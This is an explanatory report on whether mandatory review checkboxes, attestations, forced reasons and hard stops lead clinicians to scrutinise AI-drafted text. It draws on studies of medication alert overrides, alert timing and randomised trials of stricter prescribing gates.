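# Do mandatory review checkboxes make people scrutinise AI drafts?

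## What is a mandatory review gate, and what counts as real review?

A mandatory review gate is a step a person must complete before software will send, file or run something an AI system wrote. The step may be a tick, a signature, a typed reason or a click on "approve". Such gates now apply to patient messages, clinical notes, police reports and computer commands. AI systems sometimes write text that is fluent but wrong, and the gate is meant to have a person catch the mistake before it hurts someone.

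*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from UC San Diego Health. A patient wrote that a sore knee had improved but an elbow now hurt. The software drafted a reply suggesting that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The doctor kept the draft's opening sentence and rewrote the rest to say that an x-ray would probably show little without a fall or similar injury, and that an examination should come first. The reply included a default line stating that the doctor had reviewed and edited it.

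The line was true in that case. But if the Send button stayed grey until the doctor ticked a box reading "I have reviewed this reply", the doctor who rewrote the elbow advice and a colleague who read none of it would leave the same tick.

### Kinds of gate

The table lists gates roughly from least to most demanding for the user. It includes passive notices, although they are not strictly gates, since the user can ignore them.

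| Kind | What the person must do | What it leaves on record |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing; a line of text warns that AI wrote the draft | Nothing about the reader |
| Acknowledgement checkbox | Tick or click to state that a review took place | A tick, perhaps with a time |
| Attestation | Sign a statement of having checked the content and answering for it | A signed statement |
| Forced reason | Choose or type a reason for going ahead | The reason, sincere or not |
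| Forced edit or blank to fill | Change or complete part of the draft, such as an empty dose field | The words entered |
| Forced delay | Wait for a timer to run out | A minimum time on screen |
| Hard stop | Get a third party to release the action, or abandon it | Someone else's decision, or none |

A mandatory checkbox can come before there is a draft to review. OutSmart's *Patient Correspondence (AI)* describes a letter-writing tool in which the practitioner must tick a box for every new letter before the software writes anything. The wording includes the promise "I will review it for accuracy before use". The tick records an intention to review, and no later step in the AI workflow checks whether the practitioner did.

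An attestation states that a review has already happened, and it carries more weight because someone may later hold the signer to it. In the sample wording in UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a compliance article on AI note-taking, clinicians declare that they "have reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter". The article also lists rapid sign-off, visible in a note's metadata, as an audit risk, which suggests that clinicians can sign a note without reviewing it.

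### Two meanings of "hard stop"

Terminology is a problem in the research on gates. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, reserve "hard stop" for a system that blocks a potentially dangerous order, either entirely or until the user takes some significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. Their "soft stop" normally requires only an acknowledgement.

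Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, use "hard stop" loosely to mean any prompt that the prescriber must answer to move on. One interviewee described a flag with a yes-or-no question about whether an opioid prescription complied with state law. Either answer let the prescriber proceed, and the researchers counted the flag as a hard stop. They also noticed that hospital administrators switched between "alert", "soft stop" and harder terms when describing the same screens.

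The term "hard stop" covers very different requirements. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* reports that one hard stop in its set of studies needed only a click from the physician, while another blocked the order and told the physician to telephone the laboratory director. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* uses different categories, in which a passive alert needs acknowledgement and a soft stop needs a reason. A plain checkbox therefore counts as a passive alert, a soft stop or a hard stop depending on the paper, and a claim such as "hard stops work" is hard to interpret without knowing what the user had to do.

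From here on, this report uses "hard stop" strictly, to mean an interruption that blocks the action or lets it go ahead only with a third party's approval. A "soft stop" is any interruption that the user can pass alone, by acknowledging it or giving a reason. The checkbox and the attestation are therefore both soft stops, however formally the attestation is worded.

### Why people pass gates without looking

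Click-through means passing a gate without examining what the gate covers. It differs from an override, which means going ahead despite an alert. A doctor may override an alert after careful thought and be right to do so. Three mechanisms, which writers often confuse, can produce click-through or a careless review.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts when a system shows many and few of them matter. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes it as clinicians overriding numerous alerts that they consider irrelevant. Poor-quality alerts cause it, and the response is partly rational, because someone who has seen fifty useless warnings has reason to expect the next one to be useless too.

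Habituation is a simpler mechanism, in which attention to a stimulus weakens because the stimulus repeats. It could happen even if every prompt were justified. One prescriber whom Blackburn and colleagues interviewed said of medical record software that "we're so trained to click through things" that important messages get lost. The remark could describe either mechanism, and we can't tell which from an interview.

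Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Medical Xpress (2024) gives the example of a tired or inexperienced clinician who sees that an AI summary conflicts with their memory and concludes that their memory must be wrong. This bias concerns the draft, so it is separate from growing tired of review prompts or used to them. A doctor using a tool for the first time can defer to a confidently worded draft before the prompts become routine, and a doctor who thoroughly distrusts AI may no longer notice the checkbox after months of use.

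### What real review takes

A workable test of real review is whether the reviewer would have handled a wrong draft differently from a correct one. To pass it, the reviewer needs something outside the draft to compare it with, such as the chart, a recording or their memory of the visit. Checking only that the draft makes sense would miss plausible errors.

Omissions are the hardest case. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which drew on clinicians' online discussions, one clinician described receiving an AI-generated discharge summary that was well written but uninformative. It listed the drugs the hospital had started but gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers, and it left out whether the patient had had a seizure. Every sentence in it could have been true, so a reviewer would have had to notice the missing reasoning and then find it in the source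 records.

Reviewing a draft properly takes minutes. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites simulations in which clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. It also cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Neither finding tests whether a checkbox gets reviewers to do this work.

Official rules tend to assume that mandatory review will make people scrutinise AI drafts. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, the programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. Thirteen dealt with scribes directly, and in those the clinician's check was the central safeguard, but some of them required the check without defining a method or setting aside time for it. Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for more than most, saying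 that software should flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone verifies it. Even this barrier can establish only that someone marked the text as verified. Atiku worries that, without time for review and evidence that it happened, the label "draft" mainly serves to make clinicians answer for errors that the system helped create.

### Four ways to measure it

Time is the easiest measure of review to collect, because medical record systems log when a user opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Lubell (2024) reports in *Never terse, always on* that Ochsner Health in New Orleans requires a member of the care team to review each AI-drafted reply, and measures the time from opening a message to sending the reply as one check on that rule. A very short time suggests that the reviewer didn't read the whole draft, since nobody reads 160 words in three seconds. A longer time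 is harder to interpret. In a UC San Diego study of 122 physicians, Tai-Seale and colleagues measured read time from when a doctor selected a message to when they clicked to start a reply. Access to AI drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in read time (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and no significant change in the time from that click to sending. Doctors may have spent the extra time checking the drafts, or merely reading two texts instead of one. The study compared having drafts with not having them, so it cannot show what a mandatory review gate would add.

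Edits seem to be a better measure of review. Researchers often count them as edit distance, the number of changes that turn the draft into the final text, or as the share of the draft that survives. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study of 919 messages, clinicians began from the draft 58% of the time, and in 43% of those replies they kept more than a tenth of its wording. Most of those replies were therefore heavily rewritten, but not necessarily to fix errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* records corrections of names and doses alongside a good deal of reorganising, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points, moving history to another heading and cutting boilerplate. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they edited for accuracy, coding rules, legal standards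 and a professional tone. A reviewer can polish every sentence and still miss a wrong dose, or read a correct draft attentively and change nothing.

An experimenter can measure review directly by planting known mistakes in drafts and calculating the detection rate, which is the share the reviewer finds and corrects. This rate cannot be calculated from logs of time and edits, because in ordinary use nobody knows which drafts were wrong. It does depend on which errors the experimenter chooses, since a wrong name is easier to score, and perhaps to spot, than a missing line of reasoning. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they would at the end of a clinic.

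Downstream harm is what people ultimately care about, but it is the slowest and noisiest of the four measures. An error in a draft may cause no harm because a pharmacist catches the wrong dose or the patient ignores the bad advice. When harm does follow, it can surface months later in another clinic, with nothing to connect it to the draft. Serious harm is also rare, so a clinic could run a useless gate for years without an incident.

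### The arithmetic of released errors

The detection rate matters because it fixes how many errors get past the gate:

errors released = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Take 1,000 drafts, of which 5% contain a serious error. That makes 50 bad drafts. A reviewer who detects 14% of them catches 7 and releases 43. At a detection rate of 60% the number released falls to 20, and at 95% to 2.5, or five in every 2,000 drafts. (The rates are illustrative, and the formula assumes that reviewers add no errors of their own.)

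The error rate can also affect the detection rate. Suppose a better model halves the error rate to 2.5%, and reviewers, finding less to correct, relax until they detect only 20% of errors instead of 60%. The number of errors released is then 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 20, the same as before, so the better drafts have only made reviewing easier.

A high approval rate, the share of drafts that people pass without correction, does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. A perfect reviewer of these 1,000 drafts would stop the 50 bad ones and approve the other 950, a rate of 95%. The reviewer who detects 60% of errors approves 97%, the one who detects 14% approves 99.3%, and someone who never looks approves 100%, so the best and worst reviewers differ by only five percentage points. The approval rate also depends only on the error rate multiplied by the detection rate, so a figure of 97% could come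 from the reviewer who detects 60% of the errors in these drafts or from a perfect reviewer of drafts with a 3% error rate. The same caution applies to the rates at which programmers approve the actions of coding agents.

### Alerts and draft gates

Much of the evidence on how people treat mandatory prompts comes from clinical alerts. Unlike a draft gate, a clinical alert fires because a rule has found a suspected problem, so even a poor alert shows the doctor where to look. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes a typical system in two Saudi hospitals. The software compares a patient's records and medication lists with a medical knowledge base and produces a message specific to the case. It had eleven types of alert, including ones for egg allergy and the dose of the cancer drug vincristine.

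A draft gate appears on every draft, so its appearance doesn't indicate whether this draft is worse than the last, and it usually doesn't point to a particular sentence. At the error rate used above, 19 of every 20 drafts it appears on contain no serious error, and tuning the gate can't change that while it covers every draft. The number of drafts can also be large. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the software at one New York health system wrote replies to all patient messages, including the 80% that received no response.

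The difference is smaller in practice because many alerts are false alarms too. Still, a doctor who overrides an alert goes against a specific warning, while approving a draft is usually the right decision, so findings about alerts apply to draft gates only by analogy. If people dismiss alerts about a specific drug and danger, there is little reason to expect them to pay closer attention to a generic checkbox.

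## Do clinicians read the computer alerts they must dismiss?

Researchers have published far more on how often doctors override medication alerts than on whether they read the alerts first. The two are easy to confuse because the software logs the same override whether or not the doctor read the alert.

### From prescription to pop-up

Suppose a doctor prescribes sildenafil for erectile dysfunction to a man who already takes tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate. The prescribing software checks the new drug against his medication list, matches the pair to a rule about steep falls in blood pressure, and displays an alert over the order. The software records the alert as accepted if the doctor cancels the order and as overridden if the doctor goes ahead.

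In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) describe a drug alert system in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It held about 5,000 rules on drug interactions, which the organisation had revised over the years to cut false alarms. If two drugs were life-threatening together, the doctor had to stop one of them before continuing. If the combination was likely to cause serious injury, the alert was a soft stop, which the doctor could override only after picking a reason from a short menu, such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "No reasonable alternatives". Warnings about lesser interactions appeared on screen without interrupting the doctor.

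### Many overrides are correct

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed the patients' charts and checked the overrides against published guidance. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, and the share varied with the type of alert.

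| What the alert warns about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

(The review's study-by-study figures include one still lower result for kidney alerts, 12%.)

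Some of this spread probably comes from differences between the studies' assessors. Assessors within a study mostly agreed, as expected of people using the same written criteria. But in one intensive care study they judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate, while in another they judged 82% appropriate.

Doctors in the Harvard practices accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts over three years, a high rate for this field. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The figure might be higher for a more typical group of doctors. Of the other 158 overrides, 45 involved drug pairs that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 involved pairs that could cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. An expert panel had sorted the overrides largely by drug pair, so "appropriate"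 means that the combination was defensible, whether or not the doctor had thought about it.

Some alerts are so rarely relevant that ignoring them is nearly always correct. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They judged the doctors' responses appropriate in 92.4% of cases, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have scored 92.7%, assuming that it is always right to ignore an irrelevant one. The doctors heeded only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. The study has limitations. The alerts were passive, so nobody had to click anything, and the researchers drew them from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. The raters also agreed only modestly with one another.

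An alert can be correct but irrelevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, studied a German university hospital that had switched off 12 of its software's 19 types of check before launch. Pharmacists examined 647 alerts from the remaining checks, most of which the software had graded severe. They rated 535 correct in content but only 105, about one in six, relevant to the patient. For example, one alert warned that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium, but the patient's potassium was normal. The pharmacists also stepped in 86 times because of an alert and 158 times over problems that no alert had flagged, so a doctor who read and followed every alert would still have missed most of what the pharmacists found.

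Doctors could override 90% of alerts because they read them carefully and most are bad, or because they don't read them at all. A high approval rate for AI drafts is ambiguous in the same way.

### Does the response change with the warning?

A better sign of reading is whether doctors respond differently to different warnings. The newest large dataset suggests that doctors at one hospital hardly vary their response. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides were surely right, since fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and 70% concerned a drug the patient had already received.

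The override rate barely varied with the content of the alert. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the records showed no earlier dose. A doctor who weighed each alert would presumably stop more often for a history of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, than for a history of itching. Masud and colleagues think that more than half of the alerts could perhaps be switched off safely, but they also raise the possibility that their prescribers override most pop-ups automatically.

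Prescribers respond more selectively to some other alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Prescribers accepted 63% of the alerts. They overrode 60% of those for patients who had used such a painkiller before, but only 4% of the rest. That gap would be unlikely if they were dismissing every alert on sight, although a doctor renewing a familiar prescription might have dismissed any alert about it. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. The alerts were also rare, averaging about 470 a year, which may have helped prescribers respond selectively.

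### Watching doctors and timing them

Override rates also miss some benefits of alerts. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues point out that a doctor may override an alert and then discuss the risk with the patient, which the log doesn't record. They add that judging an alert by its override rate assumes that doctors read it and found it irrelevant, and they doubt this holds when doctors are overloaded.

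Their doubt came from earlier fieldwork, *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues, 2011), in which an investigator followed 46 doctors in 14 hospital teams. According to *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on the study, 48% of the medications prescribed triggered at least one alert, and the prescribers read just 17% of the alerts. Usually a senior doctor chose the drug and a junior typed in the order, so the alert reached someone who had not made the decision. The juniors never raised an alert with the rest of the team.

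Two years later, some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite. For *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support*, Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues (2013) shadowed 12 junior doctors at a Sydney hospital in the late afternoon and evening. The doctors read 78% of 113 alerts but changed an order after only 6 of them. A log of their decisions would have looked much like one from the hospitals with the highest override rates, even though they had read most of the alerts they dismissed.

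The pace of a ward round and the presence of a senior colleague seem likely causes of the difference. Juniors making their own decisions in the evening would not explain it, because most of their orders were copies of other doctors' paper prescriptions, and they read a similar share of alerts whether they were copying or deciding. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, based on 119 alerts observed at an English hospital, also found that prescribers were significantly more likely to override alerts during ward rounds than at other times. All three studies are small, and an observer can't be sure whether someone is reading an alert. Doctors may also take more care with a researcher standing next to them.

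*A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of doctors at a private hospital in Sydney where every alert had to be acknowledged. Of the 33 doctors who answered the question about reading alerts, 9 said they always read them, 4 often, 10 sometimes, 6 rarely and 4 never. Only 3.4% of the hospital's doctors took part in the survey, so the respondents may be those with the strongest feelings. One of them disregarded all the alerts and checked prescriptions unaided, as in the days of paper charts, so a doctor who clicks through every alert may still be reviewing the prescriptions.

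Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, analysed the timing of 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. They excluded drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because they could not get accurate times for them. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient alerts in under three seconds and 26% in under two.

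One common alert, about a missing body weight, is 36 words long and takes roughly nine seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Someone who has seen it before can recognise it much faster, and Elias and colleagues accept that some clinicians may have taken in the message before dismissing the alert. They still conclude that clinicians may never have read many of the alerts they acknowledged. The number of alerts can't fully explain this, since the median clinician saw only 12 of these alerts a month.

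Clinicians kept patient safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other kinds. Inpatient alerts that required a typed answer or a menu choice stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 for those that clinicians accepted with a click. But finding and entering an answer takes time, so clinicians may not have spent the extra time reading the warning.

### What people enter when they must give a reason

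Requiring a reason for an override leaves more evidence than requiring a click, because a researcher can compare the reason with the case. The *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts, and the software asked for a reason each time. For 37.7% of the overrides, the log contains only "no overridden reason selected". Another 43.3% have the reason "physician approved override", which is true of nearly any override and doesn't explain why the doctor dismissed the alert.

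The doctors could also type an explanation. They did so for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Doctors who typed such letters were filling in the box to get past the alert, and they may or may not have read it first.

Most clinicians who dismissed the alerts probably had little to explain. Pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, and almost 80% of all the alerts concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor could set off several duplicate-drug alerts by combining tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin. But clinicians seem to have carried the same habits over to alerts that mattered more. The pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies appropriate.

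At the Alabama hospital, the most common reason given for dismissing an alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. This looks more informative than anything in the Saudi logs, but physicians at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alarm and select a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

Slight and colleagues also checked whether doctors had done what they said they would. In 121 of the overrides that the panel considered appropriate, the doctor had chosen "Will monitor as recommended". The charts showed that the monitoring took place in 43 of these (35.5%). Doctors who promised to adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Some doctors may have meant to keep their promise but forgotten, which could also happen when someone promises in advance to review an AI letter.

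A blank explanation is weak evidence that the doctor had no reason and just clicked through. Slight and colleagues read the notes for 80 overrides in which the doctor chose "Other" and left the explanation blank. They found a possible reason in 70, often that the patient had taken the two drugs together before. Likewise, a doctor who enters a sensible reason may not have done anything about the risk. None of these studies compared the same alert with and without a forced reason, so we can't tell from them whether requiring one made anyone think harder.

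### A kidney-disease alert that doctors seem to have read

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) found better signs of attention. Their alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It displayed the reason it had appeared and two orders, already ticked, for a blood pressure drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept the alert, put it off until the next visit, or override it with a reason. Samal and colleagues call this a hard stop, although the doctor could get past it without involving anyone else.

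The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6%. The main reasons they gave for overriding were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. All three make sense for an alert that appears at the start of a visit, and Samal and colleagues take them as a sign that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation. That inference is a little generous, because most of the reasons on the menu were sensible and a doctor who picked one at random would usually have picked a sensible one.

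The typed comments are more persuasive. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had reacted with dangerous swelling to the class of drug on offer. Another complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." Nobody writes such things without knowing what the alert is about. (Somebody else wrote "x".)

The best evidence comes from the randomised trial of the alert. Some doctors saw it, while for others the software only recorded when it would have appeared. Doctors who saw the alert signed orders in line with its advice in 49.9% of cases, against 34.6% in the comparison group. Many of them must have ordered the treatment outside the alert, because they signed few orders from within it. The alert therefore appears to have changed what doctors prescribed, even though they dismissed it about three times in four. The trial compared the whole alert, including its medical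 advice and ready-made orders, with no alert at all, so it cannot separate the effect of forcing a response from the effect of supplying the information.

### Orders ticked in advance

The pre-checked orders are the closest thing in this research to an AI draft, because the software proposed the content and the doctor only had to approve it. Accepting the alert only moved the orders to a list, where the doctor still had to sign or cancel each one.

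Doctors let the blood test through to that list in 28.2% of the alert's appearances and then signed 32.5% of the tests on it, so about 9% of all appearances led to a signed test. For the two main classes of blood pressure drug, they signed 33% and 38.8% of the listed orders to start treatment, but only 12% and 14% of those to change the dose of a drug the patient already took. Samal and colleagues suggest that the doctors accepted the recommendation and then changed their minds. Some may instead have clicked "accept" to clear the screen and first looked at the orders when the software asked for a signature.

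Samal and colleagues reviewed eight prescriptions that doctors had later cancelled as errors. In four of them, the doctor appeared to have ordered and signed for the drug by mistake. In one case, a patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on the medication list in a visit summary and wrote to say that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and removed it. The doctor had approved the order twice, once in the pop-up and once by signing it. The alert log would have counted that order as an acceptance, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that doctors read the alerts.

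### What hospitals count as a successful alert

In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) found that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston does little to remove alerts that nobody heeds. They interviewed 22 people there, of whom 15 were clinicians who receive the alerts and seven helped to choose, design or maintain them.

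Clinicians judged an alert successful if it improved a patient's care. But according to the staff who ran the system, the administration counted an alert as successful if it fired when it was designed to and gave accurate information. One information systems employee considered an alert that clinicians accepted 20% of the time "really good".

A team met monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. It retired at most two a month, out of thousands. The committees that had asked for an alert were often reluctant to give it up. Staff described a fear that without a pop-up someone would miss something, and the hospital would face a safety incident or a citation from its accreditor. One committee member said the balance leaned heavily towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". One clinician described the result, saying that when entering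 orders in a hurry, "you might click through it because you're not paying as much attention".

These views may not be typical, because the study covered one hospital and a general invitation to about 444 clinicians brought only four volunteers. But a checkbox that appeared on every AI draft and was ticked each time would meet the administrators' definition of success even if nobody read the drafts.

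## Do gates that are harder to pass work better?

To learn whether a stricter gate changes what people do, researchers have to give similar people different gates and compare the results, and few have done so. The main comparisons come from American hospitals and clinics, and involved prescriptions and tests that clinicians chose themselves rather than AI drafts. Unlike the override logs, these comparisons test the effect of the gate itself, but they measure changes in orders, not how carefully anyone read.

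### A forced response against a passive warning

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) is the closest clinical test of an acknowledgement checkbox. It randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs). Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. One group got a custom alert that they had to answer, and the other got the commercial ordering software's passive alert, which they could ignore.

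According to the trial's registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the participants were resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two of the university's hospitals, and the custom alert asked for a "reason for override". Passing this gate therefore took more than ticking a box.

The researchers wanted clinicians not to reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians complied after 114 of the 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of the 560 passive ones (28%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high in the custom-alert group, which had to respond (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Strom and colleagues concluded that the forced response was no more effective than the passive alert.

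The interval is wide. If passive alerts get the desired response 28% of the time, the rate for alerts that force a response could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to about 35%. A large benefit therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The trial covered only one drug combination, and the custom alert had a new format as well as a required answer. Some clinicians in both groups may have read the warning and correctly decided that the patient needed both drugs. But if having to answer had made many more of them weigh the risk of bleeding, some would presumably have changed their minds, and there is no sign of that in the orders.

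Adding a checkbox to a line of text that asks people to review an AI draft turns a passive notice into one that requires a response. The Pennsylvania researchers made much the same change to a warning about a specific danger, and also asked people for a reason, but found no gain. A generic checkbox seems unlikely to do better.

### A written justification in the patient's record

Making clinicians explain themselves did change prescribing in a trial that the medical journal *JAMA* published in 2016. It concerned antibiotics for illnesses that don't call for them, such as colds, flu and acute bronchitis. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the trial and its follow-up, describes the three interventions that the researchers tried:

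- Accountable justification prompted clinicians to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic. The explanation went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it.
- Suggested alternatives offered other treatments on the ordering screen and asked for no explanation.
- Peer comparison used no prompt. Each clinician got a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the clinicians who had the lowest.

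The researchers randomly assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to receive none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months. Everyone also received education on the prescribing guidelines. The table shows the antibiotic prescribing rate at visits for these illnesses. The last column shows how much more the rate fell than in the control practices, after adjustment for earlier trends and the other interventions.

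| Intervention | Rate at start | Rate at month 18 | Extra fall, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The justification prompt was a soft stop, since clinicians could write anything and continue. It still cut prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the controls, whose own rate fell by 11 points without a prompt. The controls were volunteers who had just received the guidelines and knew that researchers were studying them, which may have reduced prescribing more than any of the three interventions did.

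It is less clear whether writing an explanation made the difference. Suggested alternatives also put a reminder on the screen but didn't ask for an explanation, and its extra effect was not statistically significant. But the estimates of 5 and 7 points are close, and the published analysis compared the interventions with the controls, not with each other. A smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of them significantly affected prescribing for illnesses that don't call for antibiotics. Prescribing for those illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, which left little room for any single intervention to reduce it further.

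Requiring a reason seems to have helped with antibiotics but not with warfarin. One explanation is that the Pennsylvania controls also saw a warning, while the antibiotic controls saw no prompt, so the antibiotic result includes any effect a reminder alone would have had. The reasons also differed in how much they could embarrass the clinician. An antibiotic for a cold is hard to justify in writing, and colleagues who open the chart can read the reason given. An override box exposes people to much less embarrassment, and many don't give a real answer. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which 53% of providers gave no clinical justification.

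The researchers ended the interventions after 18 months and followed the clinicians for another year. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, so the two groups no longer differed significantly. The effect of peer comparison lasted better. Inappropriate prescribing in that group rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly below the control group. The follow-up used its own statistical model, which is probably why its starting figures don't quite match the trial's closing ones.

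The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas peer comparison did not rely on prompts and may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. A gate on AI drafts would normally stay switched on, so the relapse isn't direct evidence against one. But it does suggest that writing justifications for a year and a half did not give most clinicians a lasting habit of asking whether the antibiotic was needed.

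### A nearly hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

The Pennsylvania group tested a much stricter gate in the same two hospitals, starting a week after the painkiller trial. It concerned the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. In a press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions" shown to matter.

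With the gate described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), a clinician who ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other saw a message that the computer could not process the order. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician who wanted warfarin could stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would then go through. A clinician who thought the antibiotic was urgent had to phone the pharmacy.

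Clinicians could get past the alert without a phone call only by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the gate "nearly" hard because of this exception. Anyone could have used it dishonestly, but clinicians used it for only seven alerts in the study.

The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to this gate or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. The desired response was for clinicians not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the hard-stop group, they did not reorder it after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, where the software only recorded when an alert would have appeared, they did not reorder it in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was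 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

This is a far bigger effect than the forced response had, in the same hospitals and presumably among many of the same clinicians. But the two trials involved different drugs and different control conditions, so the comparison between them isn't randomised. The numbers were also small, with only 55 clinicians in the hard-stop group ever triggering the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed when the trial ended.

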